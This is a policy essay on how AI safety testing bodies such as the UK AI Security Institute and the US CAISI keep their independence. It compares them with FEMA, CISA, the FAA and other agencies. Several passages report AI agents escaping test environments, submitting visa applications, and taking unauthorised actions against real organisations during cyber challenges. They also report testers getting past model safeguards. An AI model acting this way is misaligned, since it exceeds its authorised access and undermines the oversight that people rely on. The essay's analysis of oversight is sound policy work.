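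| Deadlines lead to rushed decisions | No loss of income for taking longer, and a right to extend a test | Developers may wait longer for results |
| Donors withdraw help after bad findings | A fixed compulsory fee, with purchased computing in place of gifts | The body may still need the company's permission to test unreleased models |
| Politicians replace the leaders or change their orders | None in the fee itself | The body needs legal duties, such as a duty to publish |

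The remedies for rushing and withholding seem the most useful for an AI safety body, because so few companies would pay and they release models so often. A permanent fee with a compulsory outside review also seems better than a five-year fee, because the FDA has to negotiate with the companies it oversees each time the drug fees are renewed.

There is also a case for preventing developers from choosing the auditors they pay for. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that developers pay into a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. An auditor could then criticise a developer without losing it as a client, although the auditor would still depend on the clearinghouse for accreditation.

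The proposed fee is opt-in, which should make it easier to pass and would suit a government reluctant to regulate. But it would also give developers the kind of choice that thrifts had. A company that expected a harsh audit could decline to join or stop paying, and once attention had faded, few customers or journalists would ask why.

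## Whether a national security mission protects a safety body

Intelligence and defence officials keep studying threats after customers and journalists lose interest, so a safety body that helps them should keep some defenders. The British and American institutes both adopted the language of security in 2025, which probably helped them stay open. In the United States, this change has also given security officials more control over which dangers the government tests for and which results the public sees.

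### Two institutes change their names

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission before | To "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI" | To advance the science of AI safety and spread good practice |
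| Mission after | To study "serious AI risks with security implications" | To be "industry's primary point of contact" for testing, and to evaluate risks to national security |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness, and the labelling of AI-made content |
| Kept | Weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control | Weapons, cyber-attacks, testing agreements with developers |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, such as fraud and child abuse images | Checks on foreign AI systems, and resistance to foreign regulation of American companies |

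The British change was narrower than the new name suggests. The 2023 paper introducing the institute listed four subjects for testing: capabilities that could help attackers, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Kyle's announcement ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in particular to ending the work on bias. But AISI kept the other three subjects and some of its work on society, such as studies of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

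The American change went further. According to ExecutiveGov, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised in the same statement that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. Before the renaming, in March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed AI safety, fairness and the labelling of AI-made content from the agreement it asked its outside research partners to sign.

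The American institute was already working on security under Joe Biden. In November 2024 it set up a group with the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. So the work Lutnick kept already had allies in defence and intelligence.

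At the end of 2025, AISI passed all five checks for survival in function. It still existed, it had a multi-year budget and about 250 staff, and developers were still giving it models before release. It could also publish unwelcome findings. In a December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI, it disclosed that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested.

CAISI's results were more mixed. It stayed inside NIST and kept its $10 million, but its first director had left in February 2025, and CIO Dive reported worries that departures and proposed cuts were weakening NIST as a whole. CAISI kept its access to at least some companies' models. In September 2025 it disclosed two flaws it had found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one working day.

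But CAISI had already narrowed what it published. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart had published joint evaluations of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI's full public evaluations in the autumn of 2025 covered Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. CAISI had survived as a small security tester, but little remained of its wider role in developing a public science of AI safety.

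### An order that put security agencies first

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the leading role in testing advanced models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking abilities.
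2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The agencies must consult NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. It rules out compulsory licences for AI models and provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that coverage could have gaps if big developers declined to take part, if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. An earlier draft of the order reportedly proposed 90 days.

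In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. She proposed having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff and take no money from AI developers.

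The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews by its deadline, but it did not publish the document. The framework was not classified, but an official told Axios that this did not oblige the administration to share it with everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

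Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on White House meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Reviewers must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

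CAISI may matter more in practice than on paper. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department was managing the reviews and had used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The reviews are also less voluntary than they look. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complained that the Commerce Department was claiming broad power over access to models although the order gave it only a consultative role.

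A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing internally, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The public therefore lost more than CAISI did. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

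In July, despite the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), another study of a Chinese model. By the fifth check, CAISI was worse off than at the end of 2025. It could still publish some findings about a foreign competitor's model, but most of its work on American models was no longer visible to the public.

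### A task force with 120 days

After AI models repeatedly escaped their test environments over the summer, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's AI policy. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

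Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. This started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other incidents.

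The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force will rely on existing law and on a legally non-binding accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could have unintended consequences as the technology changed. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, and the companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

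Clayton can get the attention of both company heads and the president, which no director of CAISI has been able to do for long. But the task force depends entirely on an executive mandate. If it closes in February without passing its duties to a permanent body, the companies will have agreed to deadlines that nobody in government is clearly responsible for enforcing.

### What a security mission brings

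Some tests require classified information. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are right, and the government classifies many of the right answers. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow it to test their models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A purely academic institute could not easily run such tests.

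The security mission has also helped with funding. Trump wanted to increase CAISI's budget, partly so that it could test more American and foreign systems, while cutting most of NIST's other research.

CAISI has also won support from both parties. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help American researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports on DeepSeek to warn companies away from unsafe Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why CAISI had lost two directors and why officials had reportedly blocked its reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed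 to study both under Trump's own AI plan.

Both men relied heavily on the threat from China, which is probably why a Republican and a Democrat could defend the same small office. It's less clear that either argument would protect a report on a dangerous American model. The letters also had limited effect. In November, former officials were still saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

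### What it takes away

Secrecy makes a safety body's mistakes harder to find. If the NSA's threshold is too high, a dangerous model could reach the public without a review, and outside researchers would not know that the threshold was the cause. Secrecy also makes the body's work harder to value. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of several recent models credited AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some in classified work, but legislators deciding on its budget could not tell from those accounts.

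Accidents and loss of control can also get less attention, because security agencies mostly look for enemies. Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold for review depends on a model's hacking abilities, so a model that ignored its operators' instructions but was poor at hacking would fall below it. Stan reported that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This probably took little hacking skill.

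The task force has since put control of models on its list, and Britain has gone further. In October 2026 the British government said it would consider using a cybersecurity bill to address loss of control, and would look at how organisations could report near misses. AISI is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A security mission can therefore include accidents if politicians want it to. But both governments made these plans within months of the summer's escapes, and they could easily drop accidents again after a few years without one.

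The third drawback is that cooperation with other countries becomes harder. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the American framework. In September the White House's request to developers interrupted AISI's access to new American models for 17 days, although Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. AISI is now evaluating the latest models again, after what the Cabinet Office described as work with the developers and the US government. The two institutes can test a Chinese open model together without much difficulty, but AISI may increasingly need the US government's consent, as well as the company's, to test American models.

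Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects the task force to let the six companies in the accord form a body that sets safety standards for the industry. As a partial remedy, he argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that this body should include outside groups, let them object in public when it rejects their advice, and give allies such as AISI a forum.

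### FEMA inside a department against terrorism

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which Jimmy Carter created in 1979, coordinates the American government's help after disasters. In the 1980s it spent much of its effort preparing for nuclear war. Its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 led some members of Congress to call for its abolition. Bill Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, an experienced state emergency manager, who shifted the agency's focus to natural disasters and greatly improved its reputation.

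After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress combined 22 agencies and offices into the Department of Homeland Security. FEMA joined in March 2003, with about 2,500 permanent staff in a department of about 180,000. The agency no longer reported directly to the president, and it lost control over some of the grants that help states prepare for disasters. In July 2005 the department's secretary, Michael Chertoff, decided to move FEMA's remaining preparedness work to a separate directorate.

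GAO examined the new priorities in a report that same month and found that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for firefighters, police and other emergency workers went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Twelve of the department's 15 national planning scenarios involved attacks. But GAO also found that 30 of the 36 abilities the department wanted emergency workers to have, such as treating large numbers of casualties, were useful for both attacks and natural disasters.

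Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. The levees in New Orleans failed, well over a thousand people died, and many survivors waited days for food, water and transport. In July 2004, FEMA had paid for an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which officials planned for a large hurricane flooding the city, but a lack of money delayed some of the follow-up work.

Michael Brown, who ran FEMA during the storm, told a Senate committee in February 2006 that natural disasters had become the "stepchild" of the department. He said officials would have reacted much faster to a report that terrorists had blown up a levee. Many people blamed Brown, so he had strong reasons to blame the department.

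The official inquiries supported only part of his account. The House inquiry, *A Failure of Initiative*, noted that most preparedness grants had to have a terrorism purpose, but that states could still use them in ways that helped with other disasters. The Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, criticised leaders at every level of government and said FEMA had gone for years with 15–20% of its posts vacant. It recommended abolishing FEMA and creating a stronger replacement, but keeping that replacement inside the department.

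The shift to terrorism therefore probably made FEMA's response to Katrina worse without being the main cause of the failure. FEMA was already part of the Department of Homeland Security in 2004, when four hurricanes hit Florida, and it delivered help fairly quickly. Katrina was a much larger disaster in a place with weaker defences. Still, FEMA had become less ready for the disasters that Americans face most often, even though it had a statutory place in a large security department while security budgets were growing fast.

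Congress responded with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The act returned most preparedness work to FEMA and allowed its head to advise the president directly during disasters. It also barred the department's secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions without a new law, and required the agency's head to have experience in emergency management. A statute for CAISI could include a similar bar on reducing its functions and list work on accidents and loss of control among the protected functions.

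The requirement for experience proved easier to avoid. In 2025 the Trump administration ran FEMA through temporary leaders whom the Senate had not confirmed. It dismissed the first, Cameron Hamilton, a day after he told Congress he did not think FEMA should be eliminated. His replacement, David Richardson, had no background in managing natural disasters.

### CISA, a security agency that lost its staff

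CISA has both protections that CAISI's supporters most often ask for. Congress created it by statute in 2018, with support from both parties, and its whole purpose is security. It defends civilian government networks and helps companies and local governments protect theirs.

It had about 3,400 staff in January 2025. By the end of May it had 2,540, according to a Homeland Security planning document, and by the end of the year it had about 2,400, a loss of nearly three in ten. The administration dismissed some recent recruits, offered others payments to leave and moved some to immigration work. In his 2026 budget, Trump asked Congress to remove 1,083 posts, but about 1,000 people had left before Congress passed any full-year budget for the department.

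The administration justified the cuts as a return to CISA's core work. Its quarrel with the agency was several years old. In November 2020, CISA joined state and local officials in calling the presidential election the most secure in American history. Five days later Trump, who claimed that fraud had cost him the election, dismissed CISA's director, Christopher Krebs. Republicans also accused the agency of pressing social media companies to remove posts. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave and ended funding for a centre that helped election officials share information about threats.

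So neither the statute nor the security mission protected CISA when one of its findings embarrassed the president. Its cyber work gave it some defenders in Congress and among companies, but they could not stop staff from leaving. The losses were uneven, and the chemical security team, which had already lost its inspection programme, shrank by about three-quarters in a year. This suggests that a smaller subject can be vulnerable in an agency whose leaders want to concentrate on something else.

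The government still gave CISA new work in 2026. Executive Order 14409 gave it 30 days to help issue new instructions for defending federal networks and to widen access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order also gave CISA a role in the classified testing of AI models. The Brennan Center objected that cuts had "wiped out decades of in-house expertise" at agencies the order relied on, and that the order did not explain how they would staff the new work.

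## Whether services that industry relies on protect a body or capture it

Throughout its cuts, CISA kept paying for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Security teams around the world use it every day. In April 2025 its users learned that it might stop the next day, and their protests may have helped to save it. People who want AI safety bodies to provide services that industry relies on hope that companies would defend a testing institute in the same way. But a body that companies rely on may also come to rely on them, as American aviation regulators did with Boeing.

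### A day of alarm over a catalogue

A single software flaw can affect thousands of products. In 2021 researchers found a serious one in Log4j, a common software component. The label CVE-2021-44228 let a bank's scanner, a supplier's patch notes and a government warning refer to the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, has maintained the catalogue of these labels since 1999.

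On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE catalogue's board that its federal contract would expire the next day. CISA at first confirmed this, then changed its statement, according to ITPro's *MITRE CVE program handed last minute reprieve amid funding lapse concerns*. That night CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it until March 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*). Krebs on Security's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) quotes a statement in which MITRE thanked the security community, industry and government for 24 hours of "overwhelming support".

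The users may not have rescued anything. CISA later said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with administering the contract. If so, the outcry only sped up paperwork that the agency already meant to finish. The episode shows how quickly users notice when they may lose a service they need every day, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could defeat an official determined to close it.

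The alarm led to steadier funding. Pete Allor, a member of the catalogue's board, said that the catalogue used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget and now has a protected place there, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). But MITRE has refused to show the board the new contract, so the catalogue's users have gained security but no more influence over it. In June 2026, a planned amendment to the annual defence bill would have written CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Two months later, officials accepted that a law could strengthen the catalogue but warned against rules that would stop it from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

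The scare also encouraged competitors. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has launched its own system for identifying flaws, and some Europeans want EU law to refer to that system instead of the American catalogue. If it becomes a full substitute, companies will have less reason to defend the American catalogue the next time it is threatened.

The CVE catalogue publishes flaws in powerful companies' products, which makes it a better model for AI testing than most services. Its strongest defenders are the security teams that need this information to protect their own networks. But the software makers have some influence over it. More than 400 organisations can assign CVE numbers, and many are companies that assign them for flaws in their own products. A researcher can appeal if a company refuses to assign a number, but the company often makes the first decision.

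### A label that builders wanted to keep

Energy Star faced more deliberate opposition. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started this voluntary programme in 1992 to label efficient appliances and buildings. Almost 90% of Americans recognise the label, according to Connecticut Public (2026).

In April 2025 more than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments asked the Trump administration to keep Energy Star. The next month, the White House proposed eliminating the EPA office that ran it. The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, said the programme should be privatised (Building Design+Construction's *Strong bipartisan support in Congress for saving the Energy Star program*, 2025). The label's defenders included the property and construction industries, with which Donald Trump has long had ties (SEJ's *Energy Star Has Emerged Stronger After Trump's EPA Tried To End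 It*).

Congress sided with Energy Star's defenders. A spending law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026 requires the administration to provide at least $33 million for the programme that year, according to Facilities Dive. Congress had never before set a compulsory amount for it (CommercialSearch, *Energy Star to Gain $33M Lifeline From Congress for 2026*). CAISI's supporters have not yet won a similar minimum.

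The programme still lost some of its capacity. Staff departures slowed the certification of new products, and the $33 million was well below the budget of a decade earlier, according to a letter from a coalition of the programme's supporters published by ASHRAE (2026), an engineering society. In March 2026 the administration moved the programme to the Energy Department (Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department*, 2026). A congressman pointed out that the department's 2027 budget request sought no extra money to run it (Utility Dive's *Congress presses DOE’s Wright on Energy Star, permitting reform*, 2026). House appropriators proposed another $33 million or so, but still through the EPA (ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*).

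Companies can support Energy Star more easily than they could support a safety tester, because a refrigerator that fails goes without the label and the government doesn't announce the failure. Their support is also weak evidence that the label is accurate. In 2010 GAO obtained the label for 15 of 20 fictitious products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The EPA then began to require tests by approved laboratories.

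### Boeing employees working for the regulator

Aircraft makers have had good reason to want the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stay open. Boeing cannot sell a new airliner in the United States without the agency's approval, and foreign regulators have traditionally given that approval great weight.

But the FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. They stay on the company's payroll. By the late 2010s Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work. In 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the FAA would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

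Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When the sensor in use failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

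The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. Also in 2016, Boeing changed the plane's flight-control software so that it could move the horizontal tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

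Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

A House committee published its own investigation in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and Boeing recognised that a delay that long could be catastrophic. Four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

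Delegation was only one of the causes. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds, and FAA engineers might have accepted that assumption even if they had done all the work themselves. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the delegation system was sound and contributed to safety. That is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's findings, which show that the agency had lost track of a critical system.

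Congress changed the rules in December 2020 without ending delegation:

- The FAA must approve each employee who acts for it at a large manufacturer.
- It must review new and critical design features itself, including assumptions about pilots, before it delegates any of that work.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA can fine them if they do not.
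- Managers may not interfere with employees who are acting for the agency.
- FAA staff may not receive bonuses for meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

The law also created a group of experts, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees, for example through their salaries. A month earlier, a panel had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Poor factory work caused the accident, not delegated design approval, but investigators also criticised the FAA's oversight.

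### Investigators who borrow company experts

Those investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has about 400 staff and investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It needs manufacturers' knowledge as much as the FAA does, but uses it differently.

After a crash, the board can make the plane's manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union "parties" to the investigation. Each sends technical experts, who help examine the wreckage and the recorded data. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties can correct the factual record and suggest conclusions, but only the board's staff analyze the evidence and draft the report. The board's members then vote in public on the probable cause.

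A company cannot gain much by staying out of an investigation, because the board can subpoena documents and take control of the wreckage. A company that takes part also cannot use its role to manage news coverage. In June 2024, a Boeing executive discussed the panel investigation with journalists, and the board cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were gathering. Companies get some protection in return, since nobody can use the board's final reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

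The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot ground a plane, fine a company or write a rule. It is free to criticise regulators because it has no approvals of its own to defend. In September 2019 it faulted the assumptions about pilots' reactions used to assess the safety of the 737 MAX. But others can delay acting on its advice. After a fuel tank exploded on a TWA flight in 1996, the board asked for systems to make such tanks less flammable, and the Federal Aviation Administration did not require them until 2008.

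In a study for the board around 2000, the research organisation RAND warned that parties facing expensive lawsuits have reason to steer an investigation, and that the board relied on them too heavily. RAND recommended that the board use more experts from universities and government laboratories. Excluding companies from the analysis helps only if the board's staff can do that work without them.

### What developers and testers give each other

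An AI testing institute has to offer developers something they want, because it can't keep a product off the market as the FAA can or issue subpoenas as the NTSB can.

CAISI and AISI can run tests that need classified information, and they can find flaws before attackers do. A government test also makes a developer's statements about its model more credible, at least if the public thinks the tester is independent.

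Anthropic benefited from this in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview but said the model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous for general release. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and experts widely cited the findings it published six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, in three of ten attempts. This supported Anthropic's warning, but only partly. AISI could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn wrote in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*

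In return, the institutes get early access to models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed the first agreements in 2024, still take part under updated terms (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

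A developer can give access and still withhold much of what a tester needs.

| What a developer can withhold | What the tester loses |
|---|---|
| The model before release | The chance to find a danger before the public can use it |
| A version without safeguards | A measure of what the model could do if someone got past them |
| Details of how the safeguards work | A quick way to find their weak points |
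| Enough time | The harder tests, which can take weeks |
| Permission to publish details | The public's ability to check the result |

The second item matters especially for weapons. If a model refuses to help design a pathogen while its filters are on, the tester learns something about the filters but little about the model's knowledge. NIST says developers frequently supply CAISI with versions with weaker safeguards or none. The AI Security Institute has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with sharing private tools and details of their safeguards for its tests.

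### Models that came late or not at all

Voluntary access was patchy from the start. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that Google DeepMind was the only major laboratory to have given the British institute any pre-release access. But in August 2025 *Time* reported that the institute had received Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release that March. Google did provide the later Gemini 3 before release.

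Time has been another limit. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had months.

The clearest refusal came in September 2026. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organisations had access. It was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). ENISA got the older Mythos 5 the same month, after months of talks. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the refusal a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more capacity than CAISI.

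The British government did not criticise Anthropic in public. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute worked closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A body that hopes to receive a company's next model has good reason to avoid criticising that company, and so does the body's minister.

Ministers have also made it hard to see when companies refuse access. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said the institute aimed to publish results where possible.

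This discretion weakens the institute's position. Suppose a test gives a developer fixes and credibility worth $10 million, but a damaging public finding would cost it $50 million. The developer will volunteer only if it thinks the chance of such a finding is below 20%. Developers run their own tests first, so those with the most worrying models are the most likely to refuse. If refusing also cost the developer $15 million in lost trust, it would volunteer if it thought the chance was below 50%. But it loses no trust if nobody finds out that it refused, and it would lose less when few people were paying attention.

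The institute could win some developers back by publishing less. If it withheld half of its damaging findings, a developer that lost nothing by refusing would volunteer whenever the chance of a damaging finding was below 40%. This could happen without any company making threats, because the institute's managers could see which kinds of report made the next agreement harder to get. A simple countermeasure would be to list every model the institute asked for and the date it arrived. AISI could do this without a new law if ministers allowed it.

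American officials can press developers much harder. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards and agreed to work with the government on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

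So an American developer that refused to cooperate with CAISI might fear export restrictions as well as bad publicity. But CAISI does not control exports, and a president can restrict them for trade or diplomacy as easily as for safety. In September the White House used its influence to keep new models from AISI for a time.

### Findings that embarrassed two suppliers

AISI published its most awkward finding so far in August 2026, a few weeks before the refusal. It had run cybersecurity challenges 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*).

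The report also embarrassed the institute. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that AISI had accidentally attacked other organisations while running models with their safety filters off. The attacks failed, and the institute knew of no real harm. Disclosing them was still risky for a body that asks companies to trust it with unreleased models.

No public evidence beyond the timing suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in response to the report, and some evidence points the other way. Anthropic published its own review of four incidents in which its models had reached the internet during supposedly closed tests. OpenAI, which the report also named, gave the institute GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. The White House's request later that month suggests that American policy may have mattered more than any report, although Anthropic has not explained its decision.

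Other unwelcome findings have been more general. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and says that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as those of the other, but its summary names neither. In November, the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such a warning may be bad for the whole industry, but it gives no single developer a special reason to punish the institute.

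CAISI has been bluntest about models it can test without anyone's permission. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and it suggested in a technical report that DeepSeek V4 could compete with the best American systems. According to NIST, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and found that the model did worse on some that the report had left out. DeepSeek could not stop the evaluation or withhold its next open model from CAISI alone.

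Dependence on American developers might explain why CAISI publishes less about their models than about Chinese ones, but politics alone could also explain it. Trump's AI plan specifically directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese systems, as NIST notes, and White House officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports in June.

Private evaluators face the same problem over publication. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers could not judge it. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, says he raised the redactions with Burnham that month.

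### Who depends on whom

To tell whether a service makes companies depend on a public body or makes the body depend on them, it helps to ask whether companies can get the service elsewhere, who controls publication, and whether companies have to take part.

| Service | Other suppliers | Who controls publication | Whether companies must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Partial substitutes, which are growing | MITRE and hundreds of other organisations, including software makers | No |
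| Energy Star | Private labels could replace it | The government, which advertises only successes | No |
| FAA certification | None for the American market | The FAA | Yes |
| NTSB investigations | None with the same powers | The NTSB | Yes, if it issues a subpoena |
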